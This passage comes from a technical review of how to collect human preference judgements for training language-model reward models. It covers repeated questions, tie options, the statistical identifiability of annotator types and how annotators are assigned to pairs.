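For an evenly split pair that *n* people each judge twice, the standard error of the estimated lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is about $\sqrt{(1-\tau^2)/n}$. With 100 people and $\tau = 0.36$, the standard error is 0.093, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.18 to 0.54. With 400 people, the interval narrows to between 0.27 and 0.45. A hundred repeats are therefore enough to distinguish this population from one in which everyone wavers, but they give only a rough estimate of the lasting disagreement.

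Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee that holds for any population, but it requires far more data than the approximate formula. Suppose a developer plans to fit separate scores wherever lasting disagreement exceeds some threshold, and the true value is 0.1 away from that threshold. To be 95 per cent sure of making the right decision about one pair, the developer would need about 15,300 repeats and 61,300 single answers under the guarantee. By the approximate formula, about 330 repeats would give a margin of error of 0.1 in the 80–20 example. The guarantee is useful for showing that halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the data required, but the approximation is a better basis for a budget.

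Few projects can afford even 330 repeats on one pair. Spreading the repeats over many pairs is cheaper and lets the analyst estimate the average lasting disagreement, which is twice the difference between the average between-annotator and within-annotator disagreement rates. The analyst must calculate the between-annotator rate for each pair before averaging. Pooling all the answers and taking their covariance can count differences between pairs as disagreement between annotators. If everyone prefers the first response in half the pairs and the second in the other half, the pooled covariance is 1, although the lasting disagreement is 0.

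### Letting people decline to choose

Asking the same question twice can't distinguish annotators who waver from those who have no preference, because in both cases the second answer is as unpredictable as the first. An abstain option can distinguish them, and the share of people who use it estimates $\alpha$ directly. With 100 answers and a true share of 30 per cent, the standard error is under five percentage points. But an abstain option alone can't distinguish wavering annotators from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, because nobody would abstain in either case.

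A designer who needs to tell all three apart therefore has to collect both kinds of data, though not necessarily from the same people. In simulations with 512 ordinary answers per pair, Saravanan and colleagues added up to 64 repeats and 64 answers from a form with an abstain option. Only adding both reliably showed whether to average out the disagreement, fit separate scores or ask for more information.

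When forms allow ties, much of the apparent disagreement is between a tie and a choice. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis kept the five who agreed best with one another. In 63 per cent of the cases where two of them differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a side. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time and picked opposite sides 10 per cent of the time. In the remaining 46 per cent, one person called a tie and another picked a side. If the form had forced everyone to choose, and those who saw a tie had flipped coins, about half of these cases would have become opposite choices, raising the share of opposite choices from 10 per cent to at least 33 per cent.

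*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes abstaining out of indifference from abstaining out of conflict. Someone who must choose whether a runaway trolley hits a sandwich or a plastic bag may not care, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers may care too much about both to decide. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when a single button covered both indifference and conflict.

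Analysts can keep ties in a score model by using extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that Flanigan and Si trace to Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). These extensions make a tie most likely when two items have equal scores. That suits indifference between similar items, but the extensions do not represent conflict separately.

Ties don't account for all disagreement, and in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the rest isn't noise either. They examined MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and attributed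 over 75 per cent of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt.

That is good evidence about which features make annotators disagree about a pair. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect individual tastes. To support that, they would need to know that the person who chose the shorter response would choose it again. An annotator torn between brevity and detail would produce the same record, and without repeated questions we don't know the gap between the two disagreement rates.

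### When the second answer depends on the first

The calculation of lasting disagreement assumes that an annotator answers the repeated question independently of the first answer and with the same probabilities. Memory breaks this assumption. If everyone is equally likely to choose either response, but 30 per cent of people remember their first answer and copy it, only 35 per cent of repeats will differ. The analyst will then report a lasting disagreement of 0.30 where there is none. Fatigue lowers the estimate. In the 80–20 example, it falls from 0.36 to 0.29 if tired annotators give a fifth of the second answers at random.

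*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people who faced the same problem several times in a row randomised their choices. It is therefore better to ask an annotator other questions before repeating a question.

The order of the responses on the screen can matter even more. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half the annotators habitually pick the response on the left and half the one on the right. If the layout never changes, each annotator gives the same answer every time and the estimate is 1, the same as if the two halves had firm, opposite preferences. If the sides are randomised separately at each showing, half the repeated answers differ from the first and the estimate is correctly 0.

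People may also change their minds. These changes are easy to spot if they tend to go one way, because the model predicts as many switches from A to B as from B to A. With 30 switches one way and 10 the other, the usual test gives a chi-square of 10 on one degree of freedom, a value that chance alone would exceed about 0.2 per cent of the time. Practice can produce such shifts. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose repeatedly between the same options and were free not to choose, and the share whose choices contained at least one cycle fell from 25 to 12 per cent.

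Changes in both directions need a different design, which psychologists developed for studying choices between gambles. In the true-and-error model that Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, apply to individuals, a person has one true preference throughout a block of questions but sometimes makes an error. The true preference may change between blocks. If the person truly prefers A in a fraction $\pi$ of blocks and errs with probability *e*, two showings within a block produce these patterns:

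$$P(AA) = \pi(1-e)^2 + (1-\pi)e^2, \qquad P(AB) = P(BA) = e(1-e)$$

The chance of a reversal within a block is thus $2e(1-e)$, regardless of $\pi$. If 18 per cent of repeats within a block are reversed, the error rate $e$ is 10 per cent, and a higher reversal rate between blocks suggests that preferences changed.

The timing of repeats therefore determines what counts as lasting. If each annotator's true preference is equally likely to be A or B on any given day, and the error rate is 10 per cent, repeats on the same day differ 18 per cent of the time, which implies a lasting disagreement of 0.64. Repeats a week later differ 50 per cent of the time, which implies no lasting disagreement. Both estimates are right, but only the second is relevant to a developer who wants to tailor a product to each user for months.

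In related experiments, Birnbaum and Bahra found people who reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another. If each answer were an independent draw from fixed probabilities, a complete reversal would have at most about a one-in-a-million chance. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, dispute two tests that Birnbaum later used to look for dependence between answers in other data, arguing that the tests' false-alarm rates are unknown. Their objection doesn't affect the calculation for complete reversals.

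Even the true-and-error design leaves one ambiguity. An error rate of 20 per cent, with true preferences evenly divided between people, gives exactly the same two-answer patterns as the 80–20 population in the table. Annotators may know what they want and make a mistake one time in five, or they may lean one way and waver. Choices within a single session can't settle which is true. Other evidence can help, such as whether reversals are concentrated on hard pairs, which we would expect if annotators waver but not if they press the wrong button.

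### How consistent annotators are

Few studies have directly measured how consistently annotators judge the same language-model responses twice, and those studies are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 of them, or 68 per cent. In some of the other 24, they may have changed their answer to "about the same", which the form allowed, rather than to the other response.

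If the 75 judgements were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 68 per cent repeat rate would run from 57 to 79 per cent, but it should be wider because only ten people supplied them. Participants repeated 74 per cent of their strong preferences and 59 per cent of their slight ones. The study therefore dropped slight preferences when it trained and tested its reward model, although a difference of this size could easily be chance. The 68 per cent also cannot be converted into a measure of lasting disagreement, because each person judged responses to their own questions, so there is no rate of agreement between annotators to compare it with.

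In the largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions, held up to three days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the two patients' sides and the order of their characteristics reshuffled each time.

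Depending on the comparison, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's own most common answer. Two answers from the same person will differ more often than this. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time will give different answers on 32 per cent of repeats, so the least stable comparisons may be no more reliable than the language-model judgements.

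People were less consistent on comparisons they found harder and when they took longer to decide, so carelessness does not explain all the reversals. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). Random errors alone would make the models disagree by the same amount however long the gap, so this is modest evidence that some people changed how they decided.

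Many participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics. They might have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone can't show which. Their stability measure pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Comparing the two, as in the true-and-error model, would have shown more directly how much of the inconsistency was short-lived.

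AI judges come closer to meeting the independence assumption, because a model can answer each time without seeing its earlier verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave 29 comparisons to two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts flipped 13 to 14 per cent of the time on average, but the medians were only 4 and 6 per cent. For each judge, eight comparisons had flip rates above 20 per cent, so an average can hide a minority of pairs on which the verdict often changes.

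### Error or unstable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the broadest case that annotators often have no stable preference to report. Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, not choices between pairs. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, for cases where the same annotator had rated near-identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such cases (20 per cent). One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

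They then sorted 44 cases with identical content by likely cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real opinion, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement failures such as misreading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

This design can't separate error from unstable preference. All 44 cases were selected because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show how often identical repeats disagree. The classification depended largely on the content being rated, and it counted every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude. But someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have no opinion, or may have misread the scale or moved the slider carelessly. To estimate how often ratings vary, and over what period, researchers would have to choose the items before seeing any ratings, then show them twice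 within a session and again days later.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Careless annotators may be too lenient, but the scale could produce the same pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

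## Choosing how many different questions each annotator answers

Asking many people the same question shows how much they differ over one pair, but not whether those who choose A over B are the same people who choose C over D. Suppose everyone ranks A and B above C and D, half put A above B, and half put C above D. The population might consist of one group with the ranking A, B, C, D and another with B, A, D, C. Or the two groups might have the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, use this example to show that the two populations look identical even if each person ranks three of the four responses, since no set of three contains both pairs. Asking each person both questions would distinguish them, because everyone who chooses A over B also chooses C over D in the first population, and nobody does in the second.

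### Opposite tastes cancel out

Models of how people's preferences differ usually describe each response by a list of features, such as length and formality, and each person by a list of weights on those features, called *tastes* here. A person's score for a response is the weighted sum of its features. If $\beta$ is the person's tastes and $q$ is the first response's features minus the second's, the score difference is $\beta \cdot q$. The Bradley–Terry probability that the person chooses the first response is $\sigma(\beta \cdot q)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic curve.

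Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have tastes $\beta$ and half have the opposite tastes, $-\beta$. The share who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta \cdot q) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot q) = \tfrac12$$

for every possible pair. Half the annotators might love long answers and half might hate them, yet every pair would split evenly, just as if nobody had any preferences. The pairs would also split evenly if the two halves disagreed about formality instead of length. Showing more pairs, or recruiting more people to judge one pair each, would not help.

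The cause is the symmetry of the logistic curve about one half, which means that $\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma(-t)$ always add up to one. Someone with tastes $\beta$ and someone with tastes $-\beta$ together contribute, on average, one choice to each side of every question. Two people with no preferences would contribute the same. If $f(\beta)$ is the density of people with tastes $\beta$, the share who choose the first response is

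$$\frac12 + \frac12 \int \left(\sigma(\beta \cdot q) - \tfrac12\right)\left(f(\beta) - f(-\beta)\right) d\beta$$

Single answers therefore depend only on how much people with each taste outnumber those with the opposite taste. The symmetric part of the distribution, $f(\beta) + f(-\beta)$, does not affect them.

The problem also arises when a population is unevenly divided. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the longer response nine times in ten, and the other 30 per cent choose the shorter one nine times in ten. The longer response then wins 66 per cent of judgements. It would also win 66 per cent if 40 per cent of people favoured length nine times in ten and the other 60 per cent had no preference. The two populations would also produce the same win rates on every other pair, whatever the difference in length. A developer might want to offer a brief mode to the first population, but nobody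 in the second prefers shorter responses.

One answer from each person can still be enough to estimate the group's average taste. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove this assuming that scores are linear in known features, that everyone's tastes are equally strong (each person's weight vector has length one), and that the designer can find a pair that differs in any chosen direction of the feature space. The method asks each person about a pair that differs in a random direction, then averages the directions people favour. If one person answered many such questions, the average of their favoured directions would point along their own taste vector. The average over everyone therefore approximates the mean taste vector multiplied by a known constant. The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

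Because scores are linear, the mean taste is enough to find the response with the highest average score. It doesn't determine how satisfaction is spread across people. In the divided population, the mean taste is zero, so every response has the same average score. But a very long response would please one half and annoy the other, while a change in formality would leave everyone indifferent.

### What a second question adds

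Suppose two equally common types of annotator answer two questions, A against B and A against C. The first type chooses A with probability 80 per cent on each question, and the second with probability 20 per cent. Both questions split evenly, but the share who choose A both times is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

If everyone had an even chance on each question, only 25 per cent would choose A both times. The difference of 9 percentage points is the covariance, across annotators, between their probabilities of choosing A on the two questions. If the second question repeated the first, the covariance would be the variance used earlier to measure lasting disagreement. As with repeats, a hundred people are enough to tell the two populations apart.

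The sign of the covariance shows whether people with one preference are more or less likely to have the other. If the people who favour A over B tended to favour C over A, with the same probabilities, only 16 per cent would choose A both times. But a covariance of zero doesn't show that people agree. They might be deeply divided about length and just as deeply about formality, with no link between the two. A question about length and one about formality would then give 25 per cent for each combination of answers, as if everyone were undecided. Repeating each question to the same people would reveal both divisions. Whether the second question is a repeat or a new one, the designer should randomise which response appears on which side each time.

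With enough pairs of questions, two answers per person can reveal the whole distribution of tastes. Ge and colleagues prove this under the same assumptions as before, and extend the result to annotators who answer with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The proof uses averages of powers of the tastes. Single answers reveal the averages of odd powers, such as the weight on length or its cube, but not of even powers, such as its square, because opposite tastes have the same even powers. Two answers from the same person also reveal the even averages, because any even power is a product of two odd powers and each answer supplies one of them.

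Two answers per person measure the spread of tastes much better than the finer details of their distribution. To estimate variances and covariances, Ge and colleagues need a number of people roughly proportional to the number of features, $d$. For averages of fourth powers, their bound grows roughly as $d^2$ if each person answers four questions, but as $d^{14}$ if each answers two. These are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be far lower. Still, someone who wants to know whether there are two camps or five should plan to ask each person more than two questions.

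A single answer that records strength of preference can replace two plain ones. If the form asks whether someone *strongly* prefers the first response, opposite tastes no longer cancel. In the population divided over length, half would report a strong preference when two responses differ greatly in length, and nobody would when they differ only in formality. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost any threshold of "strong", but they don't estimate how many people it takes. The proof also assumes that everyone uses the same threshold, but one person may say "strongly" where another with identical tastes says "slightly". Asking each person two plain questions avoids this problem.

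### Choosing among three responses

Another way to stop opposite tastes from cancelling is to offer three responses and ask for the best. Suppose a long, a medium and a short response have scores of 2, 0 and −2 for half the annotators, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the long and short responses would each get 44 per cent of choices and the medium one 12 per cent. If no annotator had a preference, each response would get a third. In either case, any two of the responses shown as a pair would split the choices evenly.

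The medium response reveals the division because the probability of choosing it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{t} + e^{-t}}$$

where $t$ is the score of the long response. This is the same for $t$ and $-t$, and falls as preferences grow stronger in either direction.

According to Chidambaram and colleagues, econometricians led by Jeremy Fox proved in 2012 that a single choice from each person, among at least three options, can identify the whole distribution of tastes. The proof assumes that scores are linear in known features and that each option's features can vary freely in a region around zero. Very strong tastes must also be rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it. Finally, people's tastes must be unrelated to the options they see, which is doubtful if annotators write their own prompts, since someone who likes formal answers may ask formal questions.

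Unlike Ge and colleagues' result, this one allows some people to have stronger tastes than others. But it relies on the formula for three-way choices, so if people often settle on the medium response as a compromise, the analyst will underestimate how divided they are.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators of three personality types. Two types were exact opposites and each made up 30 per cent of the population, while the third made up 40 per cent. Each annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The training method alternated between estimating how likely each annotator was to belong to each type and retraining one language model per type, with each annotator's choice weighted by that probability.

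After training on pairs, the best of the resulting models correctly predicted 52 and 55 per cent of choices between two responses for the two opposite personalities. After training on three-way choices, both figures rose to 58 per cent, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65 to 63 per cent. Models trained with the true personality labels and more data reached 76, 77 and 71 per cent. Three-way choices therefore helped with the two opposite personalities, as expected from the theory, but having data that identify the types was not enough to estimate them well.

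Three-way choices also take more reading than single pairs. Asking one person to compare A with B and then A with C involves the same three responses, but gives the analyst two answers that can be linked to the same person. A designer who can track who gave each answer may therefore do as well with pairs. A third option is more useful when the designer must collect a single anonymous answer from each person.

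### How many annotator types the data can separate

If the analyst assumes exactly two annotator types, rather than allowing almost any distribution of tastes, one answer per annotator can be enough. This might be possible when there are at least as many known percentages as unknowns. With *n* items, each type has *n* − 1 free scores, and the size of the first type adds one more unknown, for a total of 2*n* − 1. Comparing all pairs gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 percentages. Four items give six percentages for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five items give ten for nine.

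Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that if annotators compare all pairs of at least five items, the percentages identify both types' scores and sizes, except in a set of special cases with zero volume in the space of possible populations. Statisticians call this *generic* identification. Identifying two types requires more pairs than identifying a common scale. For six items there are 11 unknowns, but David's nine-pair design gives only nine percentages, so it can't separate two types from anonymous single answers.

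Zhang and colleagues do not contradict Chidambaram and colleagues, because the population with tastes $\beta$ and $-\beta$ is one of the special cases. The two populations that both gave the longer response 66 per cent of judgements are also special cases. The special cases have zero volume, but populations near them cause almost as much trouble. If 51 per cent of people had tastes $\beta$ and 49 per cent had $-\beta$, the judgements on every pair would split between 49 and 51 per cent. Even on a pair where each type chooses its favourite nine times in ten, the split would be 50.8 to 49.2, and it would take about 15,000 judgements for a 95 per cent interval to exclude an even split.

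The result also assumes exactly two types. With three, the same kind of count shows that at least seven items are necessary, but Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether seven are enough.

Longer rankings help because each one contains several linked choices by the same person. In the standard model, called Plackett–Luce, the annotator picks a first item from the full set, then a second from those that remain, and so on, each time choosing an item with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that even complete rankings of *m* items can't always identify *k* types if *m* is at most 2*k* − 1. For example, rankings of three items can fail to identify two types, and rankings of seven can fail to identify four.

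Their counterexamples use populations in which each type gives every item except A the same score. The only informative part of a ranking is then A's position. The probabilities of A's *m* possible positions add up to one, so they supply *m* − 1 independent numbers. But there are 2*k* − 1 unknowns: how far each of the *k* types puts A above or below the rest, and the sizes of *k* − 1 types. If *m* is at most 2*k* − 1, there are fewer independent numbers than unknowns.

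Zhao and colleagues apply the result to an earlier analysis of an Irish election, which used rankings of five candidates to divide voters into four blocs. Ruling out such failures with four types requires more than seven candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well. That doesn't show that the published blocs are wrong, since real voters are unlikely to regard four of the five candidates as exactly equal. Zhao and colleagues also prove generic identification for rankings of $m \geq 6$ items with at most $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ types, which allows two types for six items and six types for eight. This result doesn't cover the Irish election either, because it had only five candidates.

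*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extends the limit to rankings of small subsets and to choices of a single favourite. Two types can go unidentified even if people choose among every set of three items. This is compatible with the result by Fox's group, which relies on known features that vary continuously, so that the same tastes govern choices from endlessly many different sets. Zhao and Xia instead take a fixed list of items, with no features, and let each type's scores be anything. For two types and at least four items, they show that both types can always be identified from rankings of every set of four, or from choices from every set of two, three and four.

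| Each person gives | What the data identify | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | Mean taste | Known features, linear scores, equally strong tastes, questions in every direction | Ge and colleagues |
| Two choices between two | Whole distribution of tastes | The same | Ge and colleagues |
| One choice among three | Whole distribution of tastes | Known features that vary freely, linear scores, tastes unrelated to the options shown | Fox's group, as restated by Chidambaram and colleagues |
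| One choice between two | Scores and sizes of two types, with rare exceptions | Exactly two types, all pairs of at least five items | Zhang and colleagues |
| One ranking of four | Scores and sizes of two types, without exceptions | Exactly two types, every set of four items | Zhao and Xia |

Li and colleagues tested how much the length of rankings matters by creating artificial responses with a separate score for each of two, three or four types. They trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses, then checked how often it assigned new rankings to the right type. With three or four types, the model did no better than guessing when trained on pairs, but it recovered the types when trained on longer rankings.

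They then tested the methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks the same four responses separately on four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. Three earlier methods assigned about 27 per cent of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Li and colleagues' method, MoPLEx, got 71 per cent. It lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses and placing them below the ones already ranked.

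The annotators never saw the extra generated responses, so those responses can't contain any information about the annotators. Any benefit must come from the assumption that everyone would rank them last, and in a check with trained scoring models, 81 per cent of them scored below the originals. The generated responses explain only part of the improvement, since MoPLEx predicted 75 per cent of pairwise preferences on UltraFeedback with them and 71 per cent without them, compared with 61 per cent for the best of the three earlier methods.

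A second test, on a dataset called Persona, is harder to interpret. The dataset contains single choices between two responses, made by simulated people with twelve demographic profiles, and MoPLEx assigned 57 per cent of the choices to the right profile. For any one question, a method can name at most two profiles, one for each possible answer. If the profiles were equally common and the texts gave no clues to them, no method could be right more than two times in twelve, or 17 per cent. Much of the 57 per cent must therefore come from differences in the prompts or responses that accompanied each profile, so the result is not evidence that single choices can separate twelve types.

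### Scores for one person

A designer may want scores for each individual, for example to personalise a chatbot. Estimating these scores without known features or information from other people requires each person's own comparison graph to be connected. For six responses, each person must compare at least five different pairs, even if the pooled graph for all annotators is complete.

In practice, five answers are far from enough. With one answer per pair, a chain can never satisfy Ford's condition, and a ring satisfies it only if the answers run in a full circle and so contradict every possible ranking. Measuring a typical difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 80 judgements on six closely matched responses, or more than five on every pair. Even then, if two responses were evenly matched, the 95 per cent interval for the probability that the person prefers one to the other would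 run from about 27 to 73 per cent.

Known features make it possible to learn from comparisons of different responses, but each feature adds an unknown weight. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one person's tastes are identified if the feature differences in the pairs that person judges are varied enough to determine every weight, which takes at least as many pairs as there are features. They conclude that asking each person to judge that many pairs would be impractical for realistic reward models, which have a very large number of features.

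The number falls if people have something in common. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study a model in which each person has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Everyone measures distance in the same way, but the analyst doesn't know in advance how much each feature counts or how features interact. With *d* features, the shared measure of distance has *D* = *d*(*d* + 1)/2 unknowns, and each ideal point has *d*. One person alone would have to answer at least *D* + *d* questions. If *K* people share the work, the minimum falls to an average of

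$$d + \frac{D}{K}$$

With ten features, one person must answer 65 questions, 11 people must answer 15 each, or 55 people must answer 11 each. However many people take part, each must answer at least ten questions, because other people's answers don't reveal that person's ideal point. The designer also needs at least 66 different items.

These counts assume that each answer gives the exact difference between two distances. Real answers show only which item is preferred, and are sometimes wrong, so they contain much less information. Canal and colleagues also prove error bounds for such answers and find a similar saving from pooling different people's answers.

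Annotator types are a more restrictive shared structure, and they reduce the number of questions further. Once the analyst knows each type's scores, a new person only has to answer enough questions to show which type they belong to. Suppose there are two equally common types, and on each of several questions one type chooses the first response 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Classifying people by the majority of their answers would misclassify 20 per cent of them after one question, 10 per cent after three, 6 per cent after five and 2 per cent after nine. So few questions are enough only if people fit the types. Someone with mixed tastes will get the scores of the nearest type, and nine answers may not reveal the mismatch.

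Chidambaram and colleagues tested the use of types in a second simulation. They used polling data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate annotators who each answered 32 questions, and hid the countries from the training method. Averaged over the four countries, the best of the method's models predicted 73.5 per cent of choices, compared with 74.0 per cent for models trained with the true country labels. A single model for everyone predicted 73.0 per cent, so there was little to gain on this measure from separating the countries.

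### The average score when tastes differ

A developer who plans to release one model for everyone may not care about types and may only want the response with the highest average score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that if a single set of scores has to represent everyone, an average is the natural choice. People's choices never determine the zero point of their scores, so a rule such as "help the worst-off person" gives different answers depending on where the analyst sets each person's zero. An average avoids this problem because adding a constant to one person's scores raises the average of every response equally and doesn't change the ranking.

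That argument doesn't show that the average measures what people care about. In a Bradley–Terry model, a large score difference means that someone chooses consistently. A careless annotator with strong feelings will therefore have small score differences and count for less in the average than a careful annotator with mild feelings.

Collecting one anonymous answer per annotator can't reveal the average score across annotators if each type of annotator can have any scores at all. According to Shirali and colleagues, with unlimited data the usual training methods instead rank responses by *Borda count*, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn at random from the dataset.

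In one of their examples, two equally common types of people score three responses. The first type gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. The Borda count also ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2 per cent of the dataset and the other two appear equally often. If the third response's share rises to 4 per cent, the Borda count ranks the first response highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

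In another example, one type strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average score, but the Borda count favours medium ones. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. Medium summaries would also win a vote against either of the others, with 50.3 per cent of choices, so a developer who wants to please a majority might reasonably prefer them.

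A second answer from each person makes it possible to correct part of the error. If score differences for a pair have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ across people, the share who choose the first response is approximately

$$\sigma(\mu) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\mu)\,v$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic curve. Ordinary training in effect ignores the second term. Linked answers from the same person provide information about $v$, and Shirali and colleagues use them to build a first-order correction to the training objective.

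Such corrections work best when people don't differ too much. If half the population puts A one point above B and half puts it two points below, 43 per cent choose A. The mean alone predicts 38 per cent, and adding the variance term gives 44. If both gaps double, 45 per cent choose A, but the mean alone predicts 27 per cent and adding the variance term gives 68.

An exact method exists if the designer knows everyone's type and gets an answer from every type on every pair, but it wastes most of the data. Take the population with the larger gaps, where one type puts A two points above B and the other puts it four below, so that the average difference is −1. If one annotator of each type judges the pair, both choose A 1.6 per cent of the time and both choose B 11.7 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.135, its logarithm is −2, and dividing by the number of types gives −1, the correct average.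 This works because the odds of independent choices multiply, so their logarithms add. (Pooling all the answers and fitting one score difference would give −0.2.)

The calculation uses only the 13 per cent of cases in which the two annotators agree. If there were ten types, each evenly split, all ten would agree only 0.2 per cent of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that any method that trains the language model directly on the choices, and is sure to find the right average with enough data, must ignore every case of disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and then averaging the scores uses all the answers, but requires more training and storage.

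Ge and colleagues can recover the average from single answers because they assume much more about people's scores. When the features are known, another method uses pairs of responses that barely differ, and it does not require everyone's tastes to be equally strong. The logistic curve is almost straight near its centre, where $\sigma(t)$ is about $1/2 + t/4$, so the share of people who choose the first response in such a pair is about one half plus a quarter of the average score difference.

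In the earlier example, A won 54 per cent of judgements despite its lower average score. If the designer could create two responses that differed in the same way but only a tenth as much, the one resembling A would win 49.0 per cent, which correctly ranks it lower. But a 95 per cent interval would need about 10,500 judgements on that pair to exclude an even split, and annotators would have to notice such a small difference.

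## Deciding which annotators judge which pairs

Suppose a designer wants 120 judgements on two pairs, A with B and B with C, and will get 60 from crowdworkers and 60 from experts. The comparison graph is the same however the designer assigns the pairs to the two pools, but what the data can reveal depends on that assignment.

In a *nested* assignment, each pool judges its own pairs. For example, the crowdworkers compare A with B 60 times, and the experts compare B with C 60 times. In a *crossed* assignment, each pool judges both pairs, 30 times each. In a *linked* assignment, the pools share only some pairs. The crowdworkers might compare A with B 40 times and B with C 20 times, while the experts compare only B with C, 60 times.

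Suppose the designer chooses the nested assignment, and 67 per cent of the crowdworkers choose A over B while 67 per cent of the experts choose B over C. At least two very different populations could produce these results:

| Population | Crowd: A over B (asked) | Experts: B over C (asked) | Crowd: B over C (not asked) | Experts: A over B (not asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tastes | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
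| Opposed tastes | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% |

If the pools share their tastes, A really is better than B, and B better than C. If their tastes are opposed, the crowdworkers dislike B, the experts like it, and all three items have the same average score across the two pools. The nested data rank A first and C last either way. (With a third pool on a third pair, they could even show a cycle that no annotator holds.)

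The crossed assignment lets us distinguish the two populations. If tastes are opposed, the pools differ by 33 percentage points on each pair, with a standard error of about 12. The linked assignment measures the difference on B with C equally well, because 20 and 60 judgements give the same standard error as 30 and 30. But it gives no estimate of how the pools differ on A with B.

### What cancels in a comparison

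Nesting is a bigger problem when annotators give marks instead of choosing. If one examiner marks everything ten points lower than another, the essays that examiner marks look worse even if both examiners would rank all the essays identically. An examiner's severity cancels in a paired comparison, because the choice depends only on the difference between the two essays' scores.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) applies this property to ratings. Eight psychiatric clinicians used sliders to rate five possible answers to each question from 0 to 100. For each pair of answers, the analysis kept only which one the clinician had rated higher, so a clinician's tendency to rate high or low did not affect the result.

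Other differences between annotators don't cancel. If annotator *a* sees item *i* first and item *j* second, a model that includes the main ones is

$$P(a \text{ chooses } i) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a\,[(s_i + \delta_{ai}) - (s_j + \delta_{aj})]\big)$$

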